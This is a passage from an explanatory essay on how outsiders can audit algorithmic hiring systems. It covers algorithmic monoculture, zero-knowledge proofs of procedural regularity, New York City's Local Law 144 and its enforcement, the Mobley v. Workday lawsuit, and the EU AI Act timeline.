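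Their argument about numbers is convincing but limited. They also see little value in passing the first screening if it doesn't lead to a job. But counting the people without a job after one round of hiring doesn't show how long each of them stays unemployed. It is usually worse for one person to miss ten rounds than for ten people to miss one each, and someone is more likely to miss that many if one bad afternoon with the games counts against them for 330 days.

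Shared algorithms can also make hiring worse for employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. If both use the same ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the ranking's second choice and is exposed to the same errors. If each uses its own recruiters, the second firm judges the candidates independently, and its first choice is often still available. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be more accurate than either firm's recruiters, and adopting it can be each firm's best option whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither adopted it. An auditor at either firm would correctly report that the algorithm is more accurate than the firm's recruiters.

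Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms can together learn more than a single algorithm of similar quality. They suggest combining many algorithms into one shared algorithm, which did as well or better in their simulations, but they doubt whether this is practical. An outside auditor could still see the effect only by looking at many employers together.

### Proving what a secret system did

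A mathematical proof can replace some kinds of access altogether. Suppose the company that scored CK wanted to show that it had used the same formula for her as for everybody else, without revealing the formula or other people's files. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, explain how a company could do this:

1. Before deciding any cases, the company seals its formula in a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, and publishes the envelope. Nobody can read the formula from it, and the company can't swap the contents later.
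2. For each applicant, the company also seals the data it used and the score it gave.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the formula in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the score in the third. Anyone can check the proof without opening the envelopes.
4. If an applicant sues, a court can order the company to open the envelopes and see whether they contain what it claimed.

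A proof can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling the friend which is which. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the other person can always answer correctly. If the balls were identical, that person would have to guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million tries. The friend ends up convinced but still can't tell which ball is which colour. Proofs about software use much more complicated mathematics, but they also rely on challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail.

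With such proofs, CK could have checked whether the company applied one formula to everybody without needing 25 other people's named profiles. If the company opened her data envelope for her, she could also check that it had used the right facts about her. A company could still refuse to open an envelope or claim to have lost the key. Everyone would then know that it had broken its promise, but not what the envelope contained. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could assume the worst about the contents.

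The proof leaves people with one less thing to take on trust, but it doesn't show that the formula is fair. A company could seal the rule "refuse everyone from the north of the city", apply it to every applicant and prove that it had done so. Kroll and colleagues call the property they can prove procedural regularity, and say that it doesn't make a rule good policy. Proofs can also establish some narrower facts about a rule, such as that an applicant's score would be the same if their recorded gender were reversed. Like rerunning a file with one fact changed, this misses other details that reveal gender, such as attendance at a women's college.

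Such proofs used to be too slow for large models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) mentions a scheme that takes up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Proving 4.2 million hiring decisions one after another, at 15 minutes each, would take about 120 years.

Zhang and colleagues' system proves a fairness measure, a limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates, without proving individual decisions. It calculates this limit from the model's secret parameters and statistics about the groups, such as the difference between their average incomes and how much individuals differ from those averages. A proof for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds, which the researchers estimate is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

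The result holds only for people who fit the statistics used in the proof. If a company used national census figures, the proof might not apply to the 2,404 people who apply for a particular job. A model could have a valid proof of fairness and still fail at individual positions, much as the pymetrics models passed when pooled. Someone also still has to choose which of several conflicting measures of fairness the system should target.

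*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes software that fits zero-knowledge proofs into ordinary audits, and demonstrates it on a financial risk model. It leaves trials with real companies and checks of dataset fairness to future work. Working prototypes exist, but the evidence for them comes from benchmarks and demonstrations.

### What the law lets outsiders demand

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law that requires hiring audits. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have the tools tested for bias and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The audits measure impact ratios by race and sex but not by age or disability.

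Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit that was public as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or around ten, had a public audit. An employer without one may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be breaking the law, and an applicant can't tell which.

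The city often couldn't tell whether employers were complying either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits. The city department has since promised more active enforcement.

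An audit that fully complies with the city's rules could still miss what happened at pymetrics. The rules let a vendor give an auditor past data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example appears to merge all of it before calculating the ratio. Calculated that way, the pymetrics ratio for Black applicants would be a reassuring 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require a separate ratio for each position.

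The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but auditors can't examine tools they don't know about.

Other states have different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The notice helps applicants know what to complain about but doesn't give them evidence of discrimination. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect.

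In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. Under this legal theory, a rule can be discriminatory because of its unequal results. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* also reports that the employment agency deleted its guidance on measuring such results in algorithms. The four-fifths rule still exists, but applicants who want to use it now depend more on private lawsuits.

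The most important of these is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its tools had screened out applicants because of their race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. It covers people who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations", as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The judge reasoned that the applicants can use shared evidence to establish whether the system disadvantages older people. A comparison of thousands of applicants might show far more about this than one person's rejection would.

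A lawsuit can force a company to hand over data and design records that ordinary applicants could not obtain, but it is a slow way to audit a system, and much of the evidence may stay confidential. In the suit against Workday, the company argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. The judge disagreed, and in June she also let claims under California law proceed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By then the suit was three years old, and the court had still not decided whether the software discriminates.

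In the European Union, the 2025 ruling in CK's case helps people contest mistakes in their own files, but it doesn't give them other applicants' results, which they would need to find unequal outcomes.

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that filter job applications. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the hiring rules take effect, much outside scrutiny of hiring software in Europe will still depend on older privacy and discrimination laws, or on companies that volunteer.

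Some organisations voluntarily let outsiders examine their systems. Amsterdam gave reporters its code and documents when they asked, and pymetrics gave researchers its records without knowing what they would find. Both then received bad publicity that a more secretive organisation would have avoided. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own study will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access to hiring algorithms, similar to their existing right under the EU's Digital Services Act to data from platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.
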